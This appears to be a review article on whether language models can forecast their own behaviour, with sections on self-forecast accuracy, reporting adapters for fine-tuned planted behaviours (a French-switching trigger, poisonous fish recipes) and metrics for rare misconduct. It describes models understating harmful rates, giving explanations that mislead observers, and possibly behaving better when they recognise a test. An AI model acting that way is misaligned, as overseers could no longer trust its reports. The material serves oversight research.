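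The figure of +0.35 makes other models look better informed about the target than it is about itself. At least part of their advantage probably comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time and checks whether they fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. On average, the answers had a correlation of +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, a difference of only 0.02. The question about AI agents in general produced a similar difference, although it didn't mention the model.

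Average error gives a less clear ranking than correlation. Forecasts from a description had a smaller average error when the model answered about itself than when it answered about agents in general, because forecasting 0 per cent is often nearly right for rare behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar consider the general question with exact items the best calibrated, and it has the smallest bias of the questions in the table. But its average error is no smaller than the self-forecast's, so large errors in both directions must be cancelling out.

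### Wording and past records

The general question could have succeeded because it still described the situation using "you", which might have led the model to simulate itself. To check this, the researchers rewrote the instructions in the third person for the six smaller models. With exact items, the correlation was +0.37 for the question about the model itself and +0.38 for the general one. Removing every "you" from the instructions and the question therefore did not lower the correlation.

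Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether models make better use of their own records than an outsider does, and found no advantage. When models were shown their measured rates under some conditions and asked about the rest, the correlation was +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached +0.28. Because the analyst might have been better at the task, the researchers also had each of the smaller models read every other model's record. The correlation was +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another's.

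### How much there was to know

Noise in the measured rates lowers every correlation, so each one has to be compared with its noise ceiling, the most that a perfect forecaster could score. If a model's true rates differ between conditions with a variance of V, and measurement adds random error with a variance of E, the ceiling is about:

Noise ceiling = √[V / (V + E)]

For example, suppose the true rates average 30 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a researcher measures each with 20 questions. Then V is 0.0225, E is about 0.0094, and the ceiling is about 0.84. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceilings by simulating repeated measurements and left out cases with a ceiling below about 0.71. Self-forecasts with exact items typically reached 27 per cent of the ceiling, so measurement noise doesn't explain most of their weakness.

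Self-knowledge also can't help much if all models behave alike. To estimate how much of the behaviour was specific to one model, the researchers used:

Model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' behaviour / noise ceiling)²

If the correlation is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8, the share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model is 1 − (0.6/0.8)² = 0.44. The other 56 per cent follows the same pattern as in other models.

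The model-specific share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because mostly the same subjects are hard for different models. It was about 0.10 for choosing wrong answers that earned more points, 0.76 for demographic bias and 0.97 for breaking airline policy. The lack of a self-advantage on exam questions is therefore weak evidence against self-knowledge, since very little about exam accuracy was specific to each model. Demographic bias is a better test, and there the self-forecast and the general question both had a correlation of +0.26.

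The airline result is harder to interpret, despite its high share. Each model's correlation came from only seven conditions, and the model was given only the start of each interaction, so a forecast could also be poor because long conversations are hard to predict. All the shares are upper limits, because a model could behave consistently in ways it cannot report.

Blandfort and Pawar also measured what self-forecasts add to predictions based on other models' behaviour. They used a partial correlation, which removes from both the forecasts and the measured rates whatever other models' behaviour can predict, then correlates what remains. It averaged +0.12 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.20) for self-forecasts with exact items and +0.04, which could be due to chance, for self-forecasts from a description.

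The partial correlation left after this control was small, at 0.12, and explains about 1.4 per cent of the remaining variation. Even this may not be self-knowledge, because the forecasts could reflect something in the test items that affects assistants in general but that the average of this group of models does not capture.

### The flattering bias

Asking models about themselves had a clearer effect on how high their forecasts were. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, forecasts made from a description were 15 percentage points lower when models were asked about themselves than when they were asked about AI agents in general. With exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, asking models about themselves raised the forecast.

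In the tests of wording, 72 per cent of the smaller models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent of their answers about agents in general. Asking what "you" would do seems to prompt a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while asking about agents in general seems to prompt an estimate of frequency.

A flattering answer isn't always less accurate. In the evaluation of choosing wrong answers that scored higher, self-forecasts from a description were 2 points too low on average, while the general forecasts were 31 points too high. This evaluation had the largest difference between the two questions, and without it the average difference would be about 11 points instead of 15. In the other five evaluations, the self-forecasts had the larger bias. For using forbidden tools, for example, they were 42 points too low, compared with 35 for the general forecasts.

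Larger models didn't clearly do better. On the four evaluations suitable for comparing them, the correlation for self-forecasts from a description was only 0.02 higher for the leading models than for the smaller ones. The interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible.

### Self-reports without a harder baseline

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *AGENTHABIT* how a result can look more positive without these baselines. They recorded 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and classified the models' habits on 23 questions, such as when the agent asks the user for more information. They then asked 14 of the models to choose the option that best described their typical behaviour. The models picked their most common behaviour on 50.9 per cent of the questions, compared with 33.3 per cent for random choice.

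The models' behaviour differed in consistent ways. When the researchers built one profile of each model from half the tasks and another from the other half, a profile's closest match belonged to the same model about 90 per cent of the time. But any two models' profiles also overlapped by about 80 per cent on average, so a description of a typical assistant would probably have beaten the 33.3 per cent expected from random choice, and might have been as accurate as the self-reports.

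### Explanations that help an observer

Other evidence suggests that models can reveal something specific to themselves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for a decision and an explanation, for example whether a patient had heart disease and why. A second model then predicted the first model's decision in a similar case, such as a patient of a different age, with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

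Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

Any sensible explanation might help, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. A model's own explanations did better in all five families tested, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of gain:

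| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

The advantage is consistent but small. Another model's explanation provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit of the model's own, so most of that benefit came from information that an outsider could also supply. Some of the rest may come from hidden reasoning that a model can see when it explains itself, but not all of it, because the Gemma models don't produce such reasoning and still had an advantage. Similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained could still account for the advantage, since none of the replacement explanations came from a closely related model.

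Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

### Reports of planted behaviours

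*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) studies seven versions of Qwen3-14B, each fine-tuned to have an unusual behaviour. One answered in French whenever a prompt contained a particular code, and another put poisonous ingredients in fish recipes. A typical assistant does neither, so a model can't report these behaviours correctly by describing AI assistants in general.

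When asked whether there was anything unusual about how they responded, these models mostly didn't mention the planted behaviour. The researchers then trained a small set of extra weights, called a reporting adapter, for each model. The training made the model's internal activity when it described itself more like its activity on the data used to plant the behaviour.

They asked each model 100 questions, took five replies to each, and counted a hit if at least one of the five described the behaviour. The average hit rate was 0.66 with the new adapters and 0.39 with an earlier method that uses one adapter for all models. These averages include an eighth model, a control with no hidden behaviour. With the new adapters, 29 per cent of replies described a distinctive behaviour that the model didn't have, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier method.

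Kutsyk and Zieliński also trained adapters at five stages of fine-tuning a model to switch to French. The hit rate of the reports was at most 0.08 while the behaviour was absent or weak, and above 0.50 once the model had acquired it. This suggests that the adapters draw on the model's internal state as well as the content of the training data.

The study is good evidence that a model can contain information about its own unusual behaviour that ordinary questions don't bring out. But the method requires access to the model's weights and its fine-tuning data, and the data may already reveal the behaviour. The reports also don't include an estimate of how often the behaviour will occur, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. And an overseer who didn't already know the behaviour would have to work out which reports described real behaviour.

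### Single responses and general tendencies

These studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of forecast. Binder and colleagues asked about one short response to a prompt that the model could see. A model can forecast that by working out the response internally. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would do something across many situations. They suggest that no single step of the model's processing contains such a rate, so the model may have no internal value to report. In their fine-tuning experiment, training similar to Binder and colleagues' improved forecasts of single responses but barely changed forecasts of general tendencies.

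The explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study concern decisions in very similar cases, so they are more about single responses than general tendencies. The planted behaviours are general tendencies, but fine-tuning made each one unusually distinct, and the models needed further training to report it.

The difference in target can't explain everything. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models the exact items, they asked for a separate forecast on each item and averaged them. On exam questions and other short tasks, this is close to forecasting single responses, yet the self-advantage was tiny. Training may account for this, because the models in Binder and colleagues' study also forecast themselves poorly before fine-tuning. But *Would this change your answer?* trained its models to predict their answers to particular prompts and still found no self-advantage. Those models were much smaller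 than GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and they were asked to predict whether their answer would change instead of what it would be.

Similarity between models could also account for some of the disagreement. A stronger test would fine-tune a closely related model, such as another version from the same developer, on the target model's behaviour. If that model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target itself did, the 17-point advantage over GPT-4o would mostly reflect how different GPT-4o and Llama are.

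## Training a model to forecast itself

After Binder and colleagues showed that fine-tuning makes models better at predicting their own short responses, other researchers trained models to forecast their success on longer tasks or their behaviour in general. A model's forecasts may score higher after such training for several reasons. The model may have learned only its overall success rate, or which tasks are hard for it, or how to notice when a particular attempt is going wrong. The last ability is the most useful to an overseer deciding whether to stop the agent.

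### Apparent skill from mixing tasks

Mixing easy and hard tasks can inflate AUROC, just as it can inflate the Brier skill score. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and succeeds on 90, then attempts 100 hard tasks and succeeds on 10. A forecaster knows only which group each task belongs to, and forecasts 0.9 for the easy ones and 0.1 for the hard ones. A randomly chosen success comes from the easy group 90 per cent of the time, and a randomly chosen failure comes from the hard group 90 per cent of the time. The success therefore has the higher forecast in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of pairs, and the two forecasts are equal in 18 per cent:

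AUROC = 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90

Within each group, all the forecasts are the same, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50.

Meteorologists have the same problem when they combine places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two islands. Each day's temperature is a random draw from the island's own climate, and each forecast is another random draw from the same climate, so the forecasts contain no information about that day's weather. When they pooled the islands, three standard scores still showed skill at forecasting whether the temperature would be above zero, and this apparent skill grew as the two climates became more different.

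The effect can be large. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States on a scale where random forecasts get 0 and perfect ones get 1. The score was about 0.42 when they pooled all locations. It dropped to about 0.28 when they grouped locations by how often they got more than 5 millimetres of rain in a day, scored each group separately and averaged the results.

They recommend this kind of separate scoring if each group has enough cases. They also suggest checking that a forecaster who knows only the base rates scores zero, or 0.5 for AUROC, before using a measure to judge other forecasters.

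Collections of agent tasks usually include some that are much harder than others, so a high pooled AUROC is weak evidence that an agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to forecast its own success in three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). At every step, the model chose an action and stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed.

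The training used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The main reward for confidence was one minus the Brier score of a single forecast:

Reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence as a proportion, and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward is:

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

This is highest when c equals p, so the agent does best by stating the true probability. The agent also earned 0.2 for stating its confidence in the required format.

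Some versions added a "spread" term, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), to stop the agent from stating 0 or 100 per cent every time. This changes which answer earns the most. Adding the term to the expected reward and setting the derivative to zero gives:

c = (p + 0.2) / 1.4

An agent with no chance of success would then do best by stating 14 per cent, and an agent certain to succeed would do best by stating 86 per cent, so training with the spread term rewards some miscalibration.

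### Training on recordings

Hathidara first trained the model on recorded attempts by the untrained agent. The table shows the AUROC of the model's confidence on other recordings, along with two checks:

| Environment | Before training | After training | Predictor using only step number and output length | Trained confidence, adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
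| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training raised AUROC in all three environments. After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before.

But in ALFWorld and TextWorld, a predictor that ignored the agent's confidence did even better, mainly because of how attempts end. An agent stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing attempt can continue until it runs out of steps, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. The trained confidence still contained some information after a statistical adjustment for step number and output length (last column). Before training, the adjusted figures were between 0.48 and 0.53, close to guessing.

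The WebShop result is less certain than it looks, because the test recordings contained only about 20 successful steps. The recordings also came from the untrained agent, so the trained model was forecasting the outcomes of attempts it had not made.

An overseer could have got much of this information without training the model. The untrained model's uncertainty about its next words, averaged over its output, had an AUROC of 0.741 in ALFWorld, 0.667 in TextWorld and 0.806 in WebShop. The trained model's stated confidence had a higher AUROC in TextWorld and WebShop but a lower one in ALFWorld. However, measuring the model's uncertainty requires its output probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide.

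Hathidara also compared six reward formulas in WebShop. All six produced an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, and the differences could be due to chance. Training without a reward for confidence gave 0.56. One formula was 1 − |c − Y|, which rewards the agent most for stating 0 or 100 per cent, whatever its true chance of success. AUROC wouldn't reveal much of the harm this does, because it doesn't measure reliability. The comparison therefore shows that all six rewards can teach an agent to rank its steps, but not that they teach it to state accurate probabilities.

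### Training on live attempts

In the second experiment, the agent learned from its own new attempts at ALFWorld tasks. It made six attempts at each task, and the training compared each attempt's reward with the average of the six. Hathidara tested four versions of the confidence reward and a control that rewarded only task success and the correct format.

The expected calibration error over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115 in the four versions, and barely changed in the control. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. The agent's success rate on the tasks stayed at about 20 per cent.

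Most of this improvement came from learning the base rate, as Hathidara acknowledges. Only 5.7 per cent of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts contained many more steps. The agent's average confidence was 47.5 per cent before training and between 8 and 16 per cent afterwards.

The Brier scores support this explanation. Between 4.6 and 5.7 per cent of steps belonged to successful attempts, depending on the version of the agent. A forecaster that always gave that percentage would have had a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores. The trained agents' skill over all steps was therefore close to zero.

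Forecasts made early in an attempt improved more. For the first three steps, the published Brier scores and success rates imply that skill rose from about −0.43 to between 0.03 and 0.12. The tenth of attempts with the highest early confidence succeeded 49 per cent of the time before training and 56 to 66 per cent afterwards, so training would have helped an overseer somewhat in finding the agent's safest work.

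The spread term may explain much of the remaining overconfidence. With a base rate of 5.7 per cent, the formula above implies that even an agent that knows its chances exactly would earn the most reward with an average confidence of about 18 per cent. The version that combined the Brier reward with this term averaged 16 per cent. Two other versions replaced the term with a reward for differing from the group's average confidence. They averaged about 8 per cent and had the two lowest calibration errors.

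### Separating tasks from attempts

Hathidara used four kinds of AUROC to find out what the agent had learned. All of them compare the agent's confidence in successful and failed attempts, but they allow different comparisons:

| Measure | What it compares | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | Task difficulty, quality of the attempt, step number |
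| Between-task | The same steps, after replacing each confidence with the average for its task | Task difficulty |
| Within-task | Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Quality of the attempt, step number |
| Depth-matched | Successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step | Quality of the attempt |

Step number needs its own control because it can produce a high score even within one task. Suppose an agent attempts a task twice, succeeding after 8 steps and failing after 30. In both attempts, it states 90 per cent confidence at the first step and lowers it by one percentage point at each later step. The within-task AUROC is 0.87 because only the failed attempt has late steps, where confidence is lowest. But the agent stated the same confidence in both attempts at each of the first 8 steps, so the depth-matched AUROC is 0.50.

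These are the results for ALFWorld:

| Measure | Untrained | Control | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first step | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642 to 0.700 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Depth-matched, all steps | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

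The clearest improvement was at the first step, before the agent had received any response to an action. The agent still couldn't distinguish between attempts at the same task there, so it must have been ranking the tasks. In a separate test that always took the model's most likely output, the untrained agent stated a confidence of exactly 50 per cent at the first step of all 64 tasks. Hathidara concludes that training taught the agent to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts.

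The evidence that the agent recognised these tasks earlier is stronger than the evidence that it ranked them better overall. The control's between-task AUROC was about as high as that of three of the four trained versions. If an overseer had kept only the half of tasks with the highest early confidence, the agent would have succeeded on 36 per cent of them before training and 35 to 36 per cent afterwards.

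Before running the experiment, Hathidara chose the within-task AUROC for the first three steps as the main test. None of the trained versions improved on this measure, though the confidence intervals allow for an improvement of up to about 0.06. But each comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks, because it needed tasks with both successes and failures before and after training. Each version was also trained only once.

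The results were more positive in TextWorld. In tasks with both successes and failures before and after training, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three, although the gain disappeared over whole attempts. It's unclear whether the confidence reward caused the gain, because over the first three steps the control had a within-task AUROC of 0.517, compared with 0.506 for the trained agent. The trained agent's success rate also rose, from 14.6 to 26.2 per cent.

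### Nine kinds of question about behaviour

Zeng and colleagues trained models to answer a wider range of questions about themselves. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, has nine kinds of question. Four concern changes to a prompt:

- whether a change would alter the model's answer
- how likely a change is to alter it
- which of three changes is most likely to alter it
- which part of the prompt affects the answer most

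In three others, the model estimates the probability of a correct answer, its confidence in an answer, or how often a feature such as a particular word would appear in its responses. The last two require free text. In one, the model predicts its full response, and in the other, it writes a change to the prompt that would alter its answer.

Two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the correct answer, 623, to a school arithmetic problem. Zeng and colleagues then added a short misleading statement to the problem and asked whether it would change the answer. Both models said no, but GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten.

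In another example, a prompt asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours a jigsaw puzzle would take, and told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude predicted that removing this instruction would affect its answer most. But it had ignored the instruction in all five trials, so removing it changed nothing. Removing the request for an answer in hours changed the answer every time. Claude seems to have judged which instruction looked important instead of predicting which one it would follow.

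### Improvement over a dummy predictor

Zeng and colleagues define skill as the model's score minus the score of a dummy predictor, which uses only the model's overall behaviour. If a change to the prompt alters the answer in 5 per cent of cases, a dummy predictor that always predicts no change scores 0.95. A model that scores 0.96 has a skill of 0.01. The skill score used for Brier scores would instead divide the improvement by the largest possible improvement, giving 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20. The two kinds of skill aren't comparable, although zero means no improvement over the baseline in both.

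The best of 18 models had an average skill of 0.147. Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three smaller models on all the question types together. They built the training questions from about 100 public datasets. A second model proposed changes to each prompt, and the researchers ran the target model on the original and changed prompts to see whether its answer changed.

Average skill rose for all three models. However, the dummy predictor scores zero by definition on the two free-text questions, so any partly correct reply counts as skill. The table therefore also gives the average for the other seven kinds of question, calculated from the published results:

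| Model | Nine kinds, before | Nine kinds, after | Other seven, before | Other seven, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | −0.104 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | −0.013 | −0.002 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | −0.027 | −0.001 |

On those seven, training only brought the models up to the level of the dummy predictor, though results varied by question. After training, all three models had positive skill at choosing which of three changes would most affect their answers, with scores from 0.07 to 0.11. Skill was between −0.04 and 0.03 at forecasting the probability of answering correctly, the question closest to the forecasts in Hathidara's study.

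Some of the improvement also came from formatting. Replies that the scoring program couldn't read got the lowest possible score, and training made them less common. Zeng and colleagues separated this effect from improvements in the readable answers, which accounted for 88 per cent of the gain in raw score for Qwen, 45 per cent for Llama and 38 per cent for GPT-OSS.

The training method also affected skill. When Llama learned by imitating examples of one kind of question, its average skill fell to −0.069, because it often answered the other kinds with nonsense. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of question raised its average skill to 0.070.

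### Whether the improvement requires self-access

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the trained models had privileged access to their own behaviour by having them predict each other. They trained Llama and Qwen on questions about how likely a change to a prompt was to alter the answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, so general ability mattered more than whether a model was predicting itself.

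A second pair of models gave the opposite result. Qwen scored 0.129 when predicting its own behaviour, compared with 0.067 for GPT-OSS predicting Qwen's. GPT-OSS scored 0.125 when predicting its own behaviour, compared with 0.085 for Qwen predicting GPT-OSS's. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain this result.

Because of these mixed results, Zeng and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to privileged access. The second pair is some evidence that models have an advantage in predicting themselves, but as with GPT-4o and Llama in Binder and colleagues' study, a more closely related model might have predicted each one just as well.

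### The moving target

Training a model to forecast its behaviour can change that behaviour, because both depend on the same weights. Suppose a model refuses 30 per cent of requests of a certain kind, and training teaches it to forecast 30 per cent. If the training also lowers its refusal rate to 20 per cent, the forecast is correct for the old model but 10 percentage points too high for the new one. Researchers therefore need to measure the behaviour again after training.

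Each forecast in Hathidara's live experiment concerned an attempt by the current version of the agent, but the outcomes in the experiment with recordings came from the untrained agent. Zeng and colleagues measured behaviour again for their final tests but usually kept the original answers during training. Updating those answers as the model changed took longer and didn't help. In one experiment, the best AUROC was 0.70 with the original answers and between 0.51 and 0.67 with updated ones. They think their training changed the models' behaviour too little for updates to matter.

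Blandfort and Pawar measured this change directly by fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour. The records came from questions about what a model would say or do, such as whether it wants more power. Some questions were worded so that "yes" expressed the behaviour, and others so that "no" did. The researchers measured how much more often a model expressed the behaviour on the "yes" questions than on the "no" questions. A model that expressed it 70 per cent of the time on the "yes" questions and 50 per cent on the "no" questions would have a gap of 20 percentage points. They chose this gap because it differs between models much more than the overall rate of saying "yes", so general knowledge of AI models is little help in predicting it.

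During training, each model saw several example questions and learned to state how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The researchers then tested it on 40 categories of question that they had kept out of the training. The table gives the correlation between its forecasts and its measured gaps:

| Model | Before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Average change in gap |
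|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

All four models became somewhat or much better at forecasting themselves, but the fine-tuning also changed the behaviour they were forecasting. For Gemma and DeepSeek, the change was small, so it hardly matters whether their forecasts are compared with the old behaviour or the new. Qwen2.5's forecasts fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, so testing it against the training data would have overstated its self-knowledge. Llama's forecasts fitted its new behaviour better, according to the published correlations, which contradicts Blandfort and Pawar's statement that Llama partly describes the model it used to be.

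Because correlation ignores reliability, these figures also can't show whether the change in behaviour left the forecasts too high or too low.

### Becoming easier to predict

A model's forecasts can also become more accurate because training makes its behaviour more typical. To check for this, Blandfort and Pawar returned to their evaluation of demographic bias, which wasn't part of the training. The correlation between Gemma's forecasts and its behaviour was 0.41 higher after training. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose by 0.12, and that doesn't depend on Gemma's forecasts. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that may reflect knowledge specific to Gemma. For the other three models, the remaining gain was between 0.07 and 0.14.

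The gains didn't consistently extend to the model's forecasts of its exam accuracy or of giving in to a user's objections. Forecasts it made after seeing the exact test items, the most accurate kind before training, also didn't improve consistently.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried training similar to Binder and colleagues', using 30,000 examples in which a model predicted a property of its next response. The table compares accuracy on such predictions with the average correlation for forecasts of general tendencies from a description:

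| Model | Single responses, before | Single responses, after | General tendencies, before | General tendencies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Before training, Llama and Qwen3 forecast their single responses about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer, which would have been right 38 to 43 per cent of the time. After training, they scored well above that level. Their forecasts of how they tend to behave across many situations improved by only 0.01 and 0.07, so a developer who tested them only on single responses would greatly overestimate how much the training had taught them about their general behaviour.

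## Forecasts of rare misconduct

Overseers worry most about serious misconduct, such as an agent deleting records it should keep or disabling its own monitoring. Such misconduct is usually rare, and forecasts of rare events are the hardest to verify. Meteorologists encountered this problem in 1884, when an American army sergeant published the results of his tornado forecasts.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

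In the spring of 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes, usually twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 per cent of the time. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time.

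But Finley's forecasts were much better than chance. If he had issued his 100 warnings at random, he would have had about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits on average, and he had 28. His accuracy was lower than the constant forecast's because he also had 72 false alarms, and accuracy counts all errors equally.

Finley also had trouble establishing whether a tornado had occurred. He counted one only if someone reported a funnel cloud inside the district, and he acknowledged that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the territory. Some of the forecasts he counted as false alarms may therefore have been correct, because nobody saw the tornado. A correct forecast of misconduct can likewise be counted as a false alarm if the monitoring misses the violation.

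### A model that says it will never break a rule

Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 tasks and breaks a rule on ten of them. Before each task, it forecasts a zero per cent chance of a violation. Its forecasts are right 99.9 per cent of the time and have a Brier score of 0.001, although they miss every violation.

Suppose another agent also breaks a rule on ten tasks out of 10,000, but its forecasts are more informative. It forecasts a 40 per cent chance of a violation on 20 tasks and a 0.02 per cent chance on the rest. It breaks the rule on eight of those 20 tasks, so an overseer who checked only them would catch eight of the ten violations. Yet if each forecast of 40 per cent counts as a warning, this agent is right 99.86 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the agent that never warns. Its Brier score is only 0.0003 better.

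Skill scores show the difference more clearly. Compared with always forecasting the base rate of 0.1 per cent, the agent that never warns has a skill of −0.001, and the agent that warns has a skill of 0.32. But this result depends on very few cases. If three of the eight violations had happened on other tasks, the skill of the agent that warns would have been only 0.08.

### What a clean test record proves

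Many tests find no violations at all. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent trials without one. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The trials therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. For any large number of clean trials, n, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, so a claim of less than one violation in a million tasks would need about three million clean trials to support it.

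A test of 3,000 trials can't reliably distinguish an agent that never commits a violation from one that commits a violation in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. The second agent would pass without a violation 74 per cent of the time, but would average 100 violations in every million tasks.

The true bound is often weaker than 3/n. If monitoring detects only half of violations, the bound doubles to about 1 in 500. If the 3,000 trials are 300 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which would give a bound of about 1 in 100. The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test, so it is of little use for an agent that behaves better when it recognises a test.

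### Measures that focus on the event

Several measures leave out the correct forecasts of "no event", so thousands of uneventful tasks can't inflate them:

Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

False alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

Critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were wrong. The false alarm rate, used earlier for refusals, is the share of uneventful cases that received a warning. Finley's false alarm ratio was 72 per cent, but his false alarm rate was 2.6 per cent.

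| Forecaster | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 96.6% | 55% | 72% | 0.23 |
| Always "no tornado" | 98.2% | 0% | undefined | 0 |
| Agent that warns | 99.86% | 80% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Agent that never warns | 99.90% | 0% | undefined | 0 |

The hit rate alone can mislead, because a forecaster can reach 100 per cent by warning every time. When misconduct is rare, this strategy produces a high false alarm ratio. Both misses and false alarms lower the critical success index.

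Gilbert proposed the critical success index in 1884, under another name, but thought it "falls far short of a just measure of success" because the index depends on how common the event is. He subtracted the hits expected by chance from both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which lowered Finley's score from 0.228 to 0.216. Later that year the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate, which gave Finley 0.523. Peirce's score is much higher because it divides the 72 false alarms by the 2,752 cases without a tornado. An overseer who has to investigate every warning would learn more from the false alarm ratio.

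### Scores for vanishing base rates

Hit rates usually fall towards zero as events become rarer, and so does the critical success index. These measures therefore make it hard to tell whether a forecaster of very rare events has any skill. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, proposed two scores that avoid this problem, the extremal dependence index (EDI) and a symmetric version (SEDI):

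EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H)

SEDI = [log F − log H − log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)] / [log F + log H + log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)]

Here H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. Both scores are zero for random warnings, where H equals F, and approach 1 as the forecasts become perfect. A hit rate of 40 per cent with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent gives an EDI of 0.67, as does a hit rate of 16 per cent with a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. SEDI also stays the same if the labels "event" and "no event" are swapped.

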